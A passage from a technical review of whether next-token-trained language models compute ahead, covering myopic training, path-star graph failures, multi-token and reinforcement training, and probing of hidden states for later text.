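The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct tokens about 11 per cent less probability on average (geometric mean). Blocking access to all earlier tokens raised the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, although its training had never rewarded storing information at those positions for later use. Most of what later positions needed was a by-product of predicting the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

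The local myopia bonus was 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the current token, and it is unlikely that large gains and large losses were cancelling out. There was still some trade-off on text from a collection of books, where the myopic model did better near the start of each sequence but fell behind as the preceding text grew longer, apparently because it had not prepared information at earlier tokens.

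Wu and colleagues then compared eight models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. This time they started from the published models and trained each one further on 10 million 64-token sequences, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in performance between the two versions grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. If larger models only left better breadcrumbs, myopic training shouldn't hurt them more than it hurts small ones.

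In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus had reported similar results from informal experiments a year earlier. The experiments compared four ordinary models with four myopic ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the myopic model performed only slightly worse than the ordinary one, and the gap grew with scale. janus published no figures and warned readers not to treat the result as strong evidence.

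The growth in the Pythia gap is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because every Pythia run started from a checkpoint produced by ordinary training. Some of the gap may exist because the myopic versions had not finished adapting. They may also have kept pre-cached features that the new training did not remove, in which case the true gap is larger.

The study's 64-token sequences were also too short to show preparation for a word hundreds of tokens away. Planning that helps a lot on a few tokens can have little effect on the average loss. If one token in fifty depended on preparation, and preparation lowered the loss on that token by 2, the average would fall by only 0.04. Rhymes and the ends of arguments could easily be that rare. Even the largest Pythia model was small by the standards of 2024, so the study is best read as early evidence about small models and short texts.

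### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns because it helps at one position can also appear where it doesn't help. If a network learns to recall "Texas" at the comma in "Austin, Texas", where it is the next word, the network may also start to recall "Texas" at "Austin" in other sentences. A state name found at "Austin" would then look like pre-caching even if errors on later tokens had not trained the network to store it there.

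Rofin and colleagues studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the network represents them anyway. The researchers repeated a training run exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient pushed the network towards these representations. The contribution from the immediate next move was not distinguishable from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and the estimate for circuit sharing was higher.

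In language, Rofin and colleagues trained small four-layer models on 64-token extracts from simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76. The gap for GPT-2 was only 0.12, but this difference doesn't show that pre-caching matters more in smaller models, because the texts and the versions of myopic training were different. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues used a stricter version that blocks this too, so the network also gets less training in how to use earlier tokens.

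The myopic story models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones, which suggests that simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching. But the middle layers of the ordinary models learned to represent a token's position in the story mainly because of errors on later tokens.

Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. Retraining it was too expensive, so they removed individual features from its hidden states and compared the effect on the next prediction with the combined effect on later ones. A feature for the article "An" had almost all its effect on the next token. Removing a feature for class and method definitions in computer code affected later predictions more than 10,000 times as much as the next one. A simple linear map they trained to predict tokens up to five positions ahead relied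 less on features whose effects were mostly delayed. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

The evidence for breadcrumbs is reasonable, but it doesn't show that models do no planning. If a feature for "accountant" made the model write "an", removing it would change the next prediction, so the test would classify it as a feature for the next token, even though backward planning requires this kind of feature. A linear map may also miss plans that the network stores in a more complicated form.

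In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) approached the trade-off by redesigning the network. An ordinary hidden state both helps predict the next token and stores information for later positions. Their design adds an extra step after each token. The step that reads the token stores lasting keys and values, while the extra step makes the prediction and keeps its keys and values only briefly. They trained models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens, far longer than those Wu and colleagues used.

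Separating the two jobs lowered the loss at every size, by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. Some of this improvement came from the extra computation, since a control network with the same extra step, but with both jobs still combined, also did better than the ordinary design. The separated network's loss was about 0.02 lower than the control's at every size. The two jobs therefore seem to compete, but these results don't show the competition getting worse as models grow.

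Monea and colleagues also used the longer sequences to measure how strongly errors up to 512 tokens ahead affected earlier computation. At every distance, the storing steps in their design received more signal from later errors, relative to the signal from the next token, than positions in an ordinary network did. When the researchers cut off stored information from more than 64 tokens back, predictions worsened 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as in the control. The separated network therefore used information across distances that the earlier study could not test. But Monea and colleagues trained no myopic models, so they didn't measure how the myopia gap changes with longer texts.

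### What the training objective permits

In ordinary training, an error on "Texas" can change what the network computes at "Austin", and the sine task shows that such errors can be enough to teach a network to prepare for outputs several steps away. People who infer that a model thinks only one token ahead because it was trained to predict the next token are treating ordinary training as if it were myopic.

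Although a model can prepare for later tokens and training can reward it for doing so, it may not learn to. The error on a later token strengthens an earlier computation only if later positions can read the result and use it to predict better. When the later token is easy to predict without preparation, this signal is weak. The model may also learn a shortcut before it learns to look ahead, as happens in a task Bachmann and Nagarajan designed.

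## When next-token training fails to teach lookahead

Teacher forcing makes that shortcut possible, because the model trains on the correct preceding text even where it would have written something else. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this reduces the pressure to plan in sentences like the one about the accountant. Suppose a model gives most of its probability to "a" where the training text has "an". The error raises its loss only at the article. The model then receives "an" anyway, so it never has to continue from its own mistake, and "an" makes "accountant" easier to predict. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, a model that fails to look ahead can only guess.

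### A path with one hard step

The task uses a path-star graph, which has a start node and several separate arms leading away from it. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal. Here is a small example with two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the six edges in random order (9 4, 7 5, 1 8, 7 3, 5 1, 3 9), then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7 5 1 8.

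| Node to predict | Part of the answer already revealed | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | nothing | copy the start node |
| 5 | 7 | trace back from the goal: 8 ← 1 ← 5 |
| 1 | 7 5 | find the edge that begins with 5 |
| 8 | 7 5 1 | copy the goal |

Only the 5 requires looking ahead, because two edges begin with 7 and nothing near the start distinguishes them. Tracing back from the goal is easy because only one edge leads into each node, but the model has to do it before it writes the 5.

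When the model predicts the 1, teacher forcing has already given it the 5, so it can find the answer with a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. A model that has learned the lookup and guesses between the arms has a loss of log 2 = 0.69 on the 5 and almost zero on the other nodes. The average is 0.17 per token in this example, and 0.035 if the arms have 20 nodes. The average loss can therefore be very low even though the model gets half the problems wrong.

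Once the model has learned the lookup, errors on later nodes no longer train the earlier computation, so the model has to learn the whole chain of backward steps from the remaining error on the 5. Suppose the chain has four steps and training has to find the right operation for each from ten candidates. That gives 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. A combination with three correct steps does no better than a guess, so the error doesn't fall as training gets closer to the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps under assumptions like these. They also list exceptions, such as a model already inclined to repeat one operation at every step, which would have only ten possibilities to try in this example.

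For the experiments, they generated 200,000 training graphs of each shape, with random node labels, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. The results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained OpenAI model from 2019, were as follows, in per cent of paths entirely correct:

| Arms × nodes per arm | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
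| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the model never did better than guessing an arm. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way. To confirm that the models relied on the lookup, the researchers supplied a random first node and let them continue. Except on graphs with 20 arms, the models almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. In the small example, a model given 7 3 would write 9 4, although the goal is 8.

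Reversing the answer means writing 8 1 5 7, so that each node can be found from the one before by a single backward lookup. The model succeeded on this version, so an inability to do the lookups can't explain the original failure. Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the revealed answer with dummy tokens, so the model must work out every node from the prompt. The model learned the last nodes first and worked backwards. Training this way is difficult, though, and on the graphs where the model scored zero, it failed to fit even its training data.

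The path-star result is the best evidence that models that write one token at a time think only one token ahead, because next-token training fails to teach the model to look ahead even though the task requires it. It is much less clear how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve plots it has been shown but not to set up its own twists, and they say they have not tested this. They did find a milder version of the problem in three-digit addition, which a small model learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training.

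### Drift during generation

An older argument against next-token prediction concerns errors that accumulate. LeCun presented it on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of writing 200 tokens without an error is only 13 per cent. According to the Stanford-hosted post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), this probability halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1 per cent.

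The arithmetic is right, but it depends on strong assumptions. The error rate must be the same at every position, and errors must be independent, as LeCun's slide states. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) adds that errors must be unrecoverable. If a model corrected nine errors in ten, the effective error rate in the example would fall to 0.1 per cent, and its chance of a correct answer would rise from 13 to 82 per cent. The argument also assumes a narrow definition of a correct answer. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* replies that a text only has to make sense, not match one particular sequence.

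Even if all the assumptions held, the formula would describe only how errors accumulate in a text, not the model's computational horizon. The error rate e doesn't show whether a model plans. For example, on a path-star graph with two arms, one model might trace back from the goal but make an error at 1 per cent of its steps, while another guesses an arm and then follows it perfectly. Over 40 steps, the first would succeed 67 per cent of the time (0.99⁴⁰) and the second 50 per cent. Over 100 steps, the first would fall to 37 per cent and the second would stay at 50, although only the first looks ahead.

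Bachmann and Nagarajan checked whether their models failed because errors accumulated along the path or because the models had never learned a good plan. When they supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed the path almost every time, even on arms of length 40, so errors had hardly accumulated. The difference matters for repairs, because software that checks each step and backtracks can rescue a model that has learned a good plan and sometimes makes mistakes, but not a model that never learned one.

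### Making the task learnable

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) proves that GPT-style models can represent a solution to the task, so the difficulty lies in learning it. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund confirmed that ordinary training failed even on graphs with nine nodes, then found several ways to train small GPT-style models from scratch to solve the task.

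One of his methods hides or replaces some of the revealed nodes during training. If the 5 is missing from 7 5 1 8, the model can't use it to look up the 1 and has to trace back one step from the 8. This is the first half of what it must do to predict the 5. In another method, the prompt sometimes names a node in the middle of the arm instead of the goal. The model needs one backward step to find the arm that contains 1 and two to find the arm that contains 8. Training on graphs of different lengths, or on certain trees, also worked. All these methods keep teacher forcing and next-token output.

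Several of Frydenlund's methods work even though the lookup shortcut is still available, so he concludes that the shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure. The original task lacks easier versions from which the model could learn the backward steps one at a time. Ordinary text contains many easy and hard versions of the same problem, which is a good reason to doubt that the failure fully carries over to it. But all his methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, so he has shown only that next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead on a small scale.

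Frydenlund also questions whether the task measures planning, since tracing back from the goal involves no choices. This objection matters less to the question of how far ahead a model computes, because a model that works out 8 ← 1 ← 5 before it writes the 5 has represented and used later parts of its answer, whether or not that counts as planning.

### Training on several tokens at once

A more direct remedy is to make the model predict later tokens as well. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave one shared network n output heads, small additional layers that each predict a token at a different distance. The loss adds up their errors:

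L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(token t + i | tokens up to t), for i = 1 to n

During training, errors from all the heads update the shared network. To generate text, the software can keep only the first head and write one token at a time as before. Researchers also attach such heads to finished models to read out later tokens without changing the models.

In the small graph, the second head has to predict the 1 when the model has only the 7 from the path. Without the 5, the head can't simply look up the 1, so it has to trace back from the 8. This teaches the shared network a step that the first head also needs to predict the 5.

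Gloeckle and colleagues compared multi-token and next-token training on code, using models with equal numbers of parameters. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token models solved 12 per cent more problems on one programming benchmark and 17 per cent more on another. The smallest models, with 300 million parameters, did worse with multi-token training. In natural language, summaries improved but multiple-choice scores didn't, and two-token training helped with mathematics at first but hurt with more training data. They suggest that the method may help by giving more weight to choices that affect what follows. With four prediction heads, such a choice has a weight of 10 in the loss, compared with 4 for an inconsequential token.

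DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from late 2024, used a version of multi-token training, and researchers have continued to study why it helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the models to predict the next two tokens raised it to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network and a three-node path, that training on two tokens leads the network to find the goal first and then work backwards.

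Results on their other tasks were less extreme. The lookup shortcut doesn't work in a binary tree, where every node on the path branches, and there next-token models did learn to find the path. They improved with more data and parameters, although multi-token models usually did better. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60 per cent with next-token training to 65 per cent with seven-token training. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it rose from 10 to 87 per cent. All the models wrote their answers one token at a time, so the change in accuracy came entirely from training.

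Training a model to predict exact later tokens isn't always the best way to teach lookahead. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) instead trains a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. The resulting model solved a star graph with five arms of length five, on which multi-token training with four heads failed.

Higher accuracy still doesn't show how much further ahead the network computes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed the hidden states of models trained both ways into a limited set of codes, then measured how much the prompt's codes revealed about the codes for each later output step. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. On path-finding problems it remained high at later steps, and in short paths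 the prompt's codes revealed more about the second intermediate node than about the first.

Models trained to predict the next token found 92 per cent of four-node paths and 60 per cent of six-node paths, while models trained to predict several tokens at once found 88 and 85 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference in internal planning between the two kinds of training. Their measure detects association, so it can't establish that the models used the information. Their result does suggest that the type of task affects how far ahead a model plans more than the number of tokens it is trained to predict at once.

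### When many answers are correct

A path-star problem has one right answer. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended tasks, which have many. One of their examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but a writer would have to think of it first to pair shoes with spies.

The simplest version uses a graph of parents and children that the model must memorize. The model must then produce new triples of two siblings followed by their parent. The efficient method is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. With teacher forcing, the model sees both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. It then has to learn which siblings go together without using the parent. For 10 parents with 20 children each, choosing the parent first requires learning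 roughly 10 × 20 = 200 links, while learning the pairs directly requires roughly 10 × 20² = 4,000.

The researchers measured the proportion of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. In Google's Gemma 2B, combining teacherless with next-token training raised this proportion nearly fivefold on the sibling task and a similar task with triangles. The next-token models mostly failed by repeating training examples. In models with about 90 million parameters, teacherless training helped little or not at all.

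Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training is inefficient: it can learn these tasks but needs more data. This claim is weaker than the path-star result, but more plausible for large models trained on much of the internet. The evidence from real text was also weaker. Larger GPT-2 models trained to predict several tokens at once wrote slightly more varied news summaries of the same quality, and on a second dataset the difference was not always noticeable.

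### Rewards for whole responses

All these failures come from training on text that someone else has already written. Developers now also train their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete response y to a prompt x and receives a reward R for it. The aim is to maximize the average reward:

J = Σ_y P(y | x) R(x, y)

A common way to do this is the policy gradient, which averages the following quantity over sampled responses:

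R(x, y) × Σₜ ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model still assigns probabilities to one token at a time, but a single reward for the whole response multiplies the adjustment for every token in it. In the small graph, 7 5 1 8 might earn a reward of 1 and 7 3 9 4 a reward of 0. The choice of 3 then goes unrewarded because of where it led, and the model has to continue from 3 instead of being put back on the right arm. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes OpenAI's o1 models as a major advance of this kind, because their training rewarded accurate multi-step reasoning. Developers did not train such models only to predict the next token.

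Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model compute further ahead. If the model already follows the arms perfectly, the reward depends only on whether it chose the right first node. Ordinary training on that node provides much the same information, and when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, it did no better than guessing.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also succeed more easily by writing down the intermediate steps. A model that first wrote 8 1 5 7 could solve the graph with simple lookups and then copy the path in the right order. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows something similar on parity, the task of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training data mixed short answers with long ones that spelled out the steps. Accuracy stayed near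 50 per cent during next-token training, then rose as soon as reinforcement learning began, and the responses became longer. This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model to use more text. A model that writes out its steps may need less internal lookahead.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies or only makes existing ones more frequent. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) addresses this by training a small transformer from scratch, so that its abilities before reinforcement learning are known, and classifying the strategies in the steps it writes after reinforcement learning. A new strategy in those steps could still come from a network that looks no further ahead than it did before.

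Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own output "may thus face more pressure to plan", because bad planning then has consequences for them. Their experiments on the Qwen-3 models did not test this hypothesis. A direct test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with no written reasoning allowed. If the training increased backward planning, deleting the representation of "accountant" should reduce the probability of "an" more after training than before.

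## Reading later text from hidden states

Researchers can test whether a model's hidden states contain information about text it has not yet written, which is a simpler question than whether the model plans. They usually train a probe to predict something about that text from the hidden states. Many probes succeed, some of them several events ahead in a long story. How much this tells us depends largely on how well the same predictions could be made from the visible text alone.

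### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether the hidden state at "is" in "Someone who handles financial records is" contains the profession two tokens ahead. They run the model on several thousand sentences of this kind, save the hidden state h at "is" from one layer, and record the profession the model goes on to write. The simplest probe is linear:

P(profession | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

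W has one row of weights for each profession, and b has one constant for each. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, as in the model's last step. Training adjusts W and b to lower −log P(correct profession) but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on sentences that were not used in training.

The score means little without a baseline. If the probe is right 60 per cent of the time, but the model writes "accountant" in 55 per cent of the sentences, then a program that ignores h and always answers "accountant" does nearly as well. A program that reads only the words of the sentence is a tougher baseline, because "financial records" almost gives the answer away. (Probes that predict the rhyme of a couplet need a similar control on ordinary text.)

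The text-only baseline matters because the network computes its hidden states from the text so far, so they can't contain information about later text that the text so far lacks. At temperature zero, a reader as capable as the model could predict every word of the response from the prompt, even if the model never looked ahead. But a hidden state may hold the information in a form that is easier to extract. If a simple probe on the hidden state beats an equally simple predictor that reads the text, the network has probably already done part of the prediction.

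A probe can also predict later text by learning a rule itself, even when the hidden state does not contain that text. In Hanna and Ameisen's example of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, the hidden state at "4" may contain only the number 4. A linear probe trained to predict the number three steps later can learn that 4 goes with 10 and 6 goes with 12, and score 100 per cent even if the model has not represented 10. More powerful probes can learn more complicated rules. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided probes partly for this reason, citing earlier criticism that a probe's accuracy depends on its size and training data as well as on what the hidden state contains.

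Saying that the token four steps ahead is "decodable" means that, on the texts tested, a particular method that uses the hidden state predicts that token correctly more often than a particular baseline does. The method may still be wrong most of the time, and the language model may never use the information the method relies on.

### A few tokens ahead

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to read up to four tokens ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". GPT-J uses its hidden state at "in" to predict "New", and the researchers tested whether that state also contains "York".

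They trained linear probes on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on, and tested them on another 1,000. They also developed a stronger method that used GPT-J itself to read the hidden state. They copied the state at "in" into a second run of the network, where the prompt was ten vectors instead of words, and let the network continue from there. They trained only those vectors, adjusting them so that the second run would continue in the same way as the first.

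At the best layer, this reader correctly predicted the token two ahead more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram model, which relies on how often one token follows another. The reader was most accurate with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

The task was easier because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which removed many of the harder stretches of text. The strong reader also received the tokens in between, so it already had the first three when it predicted the fourth. This can make the answer easy to guess, as with "Future" after "Back to the". The linear probes did not receive these tokens. When the text so far ended in a lower-case word, they correctly predicted the token two ahead at most 26 per cent of the time at a middle layer, compared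 with 52 per cent for the strong reader. The bigram baseline covered only the token two ahead, so the results for the third and fourth tokens have no baseline for comparison.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. When GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30 per cent, the strong reader got the token after that right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the probability was above 90 per cent. The result, which Pal and colleagues did not describe as planning, shows that one hidden state often helps to predict more than one token, especially in text with an obvious continuation.

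This interests engineers because a model that could output several tokens per step would run faster. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites the GPT-J result as a reason to expect that this can work without retraining. In *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple gave Tulu3-8B, an open chat model from the Llama 3 family, a small amount of extra training.

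In a first, informal demonstration, a model received the question "what is two plus two?" followed by several meaningless placeholder tokens. At the placeholders, the words of the eventual answer, "two plus two equals four", were among the model's 200 most probable tokens for their positions. That is far better than chance with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, but it is a single example with a very predictable answer.

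They then added eight special tokens to the end of the text and trained the model to fill them with the next words. Training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only some small added components, including one that takes the previous guess into account when choosing each token. In use, the system kept a guess only if the original model would have written the same token when generating one token at a time.

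| Benchmark | Tokens per step, one guess | Tokens per step, eight guesses |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 1.86 | 5.35 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.84 | 5.22 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 1.61 | 2.52 |
| PopQA (facts) | 1.48 | 1.91 |

Each step yields at least one token, so 1.86 means the guess for the token two ahead was right about 86 per cent of the time. The results for intermediate numbers of guesses imply that the system got four guesses in a row right roughly 57 per cent of the time on code, but about 5 per cent on factual questions. Samragh and colleagues suggest this is because later tokens are easier to predict in code and maths.

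They argue that the pretrained model already contains substantial knowledge of future tokens, since even very small additions to its weights gave a reasonable speedup. That may be so, but unlike a probe on one hidden state, this method does new computation at eight extra positions, where each added token passes through every layer and can attend to the whole text. The results measure how much of the later text a lightly modified model can work out with this extra computation, so they don't show how much the original model had worked out before writing the next token.

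### Continuations the model does not write

A plan can include options that the model never takes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for such options in the small models they had trained to find paths through graphs. Every graph had two correct paths from start to goal and one decoy path, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. In one example, both 1 11 8 2 and 1 17 13 2 are correct. They tested whether the model's hidden states before the answer contain information about the second path even when the model writes the first.

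They reused the compressed codes from their work on how far ahead the models plan and made similar codes for whole paths. They then calculated the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For problems the model solved, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy, a wrong path. A ratio of 1 would mean that the hidden states contained no more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

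| Training | Four-node paths | Six-node paths |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 1.45 |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 1.82 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models distinguished the unused correct path from the decoy before writing anything. The difference was much smaller on problems with longer paths, which the models also solved less often. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe the models' ability to distinguish the two as awareness of branches in the plan. It could also be a by-product of the search, because a network that works backwards from the goal will come across both correct paths whether or not it keeps the second as an option. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to change the information about the unused path and check whether the model's choice changes.

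### The next paragraph

Researchers can't expect to recover exact wording more than a few tokens ahead, because a model could choose a topic, such as Mayan temples, without choosing the words. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to recover the approximate content of the next paragraph. They used Llama-3.2-3B, an open chat model with about 3 billion parameters, and read its hidden states at the blank line between paragraphs.

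One method copied the states from every layer at the blank line into a fresh run of the model with no other context, then let it write up to 128 tokens. The other used a linear map to convert the states into a vector that a separate program, SONAR, could turn into text. The map was trained on about 10 million paragraphs written by the model itself.

For comparison, they had the model write from a blank context, and from a blank context plus the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. They also had it write the paragraph again with the full preceding text. They scored each result's similarity to the original paragraph using a standard measure based on text embeddings, with a maximum score of 1.

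| Source of the paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
| Hidden states decoded through SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry information comparable to 5–10 tokens of lookahead. This figure is based on similarity and doesn't mean that the model had already chosen the next five words. The decoded text matched the original's topic more often than its details. When GPT-4o-mini graded the paragraphs, 76 per cent of those decoded through SONAR were at least on a related subject, compared with 51 per cent when the model saw the first ten real tokens. Only 3 per cent matched the original in moderate detail, compared with 15 per cent for the copied states and 17 per cent for five revealed tokens.

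The comparison also favours the hidden states because the model that received five or ten tokens had no access to the rest of the document. In an article about the Maya, a hidden state that recorded only the article's subject would help to predict the next paragraph's subject, even if the model had not started to prepare that paragraph. A fairer baseline would apply a predictor about as simple as the linear map to the preceding text.

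The same problem affects their test of longer plans. They tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the hidden states just after the prompt. GPT-4o-mini rated 54 per cent of the decoded outlines as matching the real one at least moderately in subject, but only 24 per cent as sharing even minimal detail. Most of the subject match could have come from the prompts, which typically gave a title and a list of topics. The researchers call the outline results relatively weak and suggest that a model of this size may not plan at that scale.

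Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next topic becomes readable from hidden states. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and copied hidden states from the tokens around the break into fresh runs. The text these runs produced had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 when the states came from before the break and 0.48 when they came from the break itself. The researchers therefore call the model "relatively myopic". However, each run received the states from only one position, so information about the second topic could have been stored elsewhere, for instance in the prompt, where attention could retrieve it when the model reached the break.

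### The whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, make a much stronger claim, that models plan at least part of their entire response as soon as they have read the prompt. They trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal a story will introduce
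- which multiple-choice answer the model will give after explaining its reasoning
- whether an answer will be correct
- whether the model will judge a statement accurately

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the pretrained versions they were made from. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers tried probes of various sizes on every layer of each model. They used 60 per cent of the data to train the probes, 20 per cent to choose among them and 20 per cent for the final test.

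The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, strongly in the chat models and more weakly in the pretrained ones. The probes predicted the other four properties better than chance. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another of the same kind, though less accurately. Within four families of chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the probes worked better on larger models. Accuracy fell in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. The probes also predicted response length far better than the models themselves did when asked to estimate it.

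Chance is a weak baseline for these tasks. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a maths problem with more quantities usually takes more steps. A predictor that read only the question could learn both patterns, and they would carry over to a new dataset. In a multiple-choice task, the question may determine the answer completely. The probe may have found an answer the model worked out early, which is a form of looking ahead, or it may have found features of the question that go with a particular answer. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is even weaker evidence of planning, because a probe can learn that a certain kind of medical question is hard for the model without the model planning to get it wrong.

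Predicting the animal in a story is the best of the six tests, because the opening sentence usually leaves several animals possible. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this test and added an intervention. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked models to continue each with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the continuations that used one of the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues studied, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the original result. It also did fairly well on two of the Qwen-3 models but less well on the others.

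Next they tested whether the models used the information the probe had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, such as a fox prompt with an owl prompt. While the model processed the fox prompt, they replaced the hidden states at its last token, where the probe had read the animal, with those from the owl prompt in every layer. If the model relied on that information, it should now write about an owl.

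In every model Hanna and Ameisen tested, the animal changed to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases it didn't change at all. They conclude that the features the probe found are "not highly causally relevant", so the probe's success did not establish even forward planning.

They also think backward planning is unlikely. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many other animals are small and curious, so nothing before "fox" shows that the model was preparing to write that word.

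The intervention has limits, some of which Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge. It affected Llama-3-8B more than the other models, and changing the animal may require changing several features together. Hanna and Ameisen also left the states at all earlier positions unchanged, so a model could have stored its choice in one of them or worked it out again from the opening sentence after the intervention. The experiment is good evidence that the models didn't depend much on the states the probe had read, but weaker evidence that they hadn't made a choice anywhere.

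Dong and colleagues had already said that whether these representations influence the output "requires further investigation". They define response planning as a probe's ability to make non-trivial predictions. Their result holds under that definition, but the definition would also count the model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 as planning. It is more accurate to say that the prompt's hidden states contain information about the response, and that in the one case researchers checked, the models made little use of it at the position the probe had read.

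### Events in a long story

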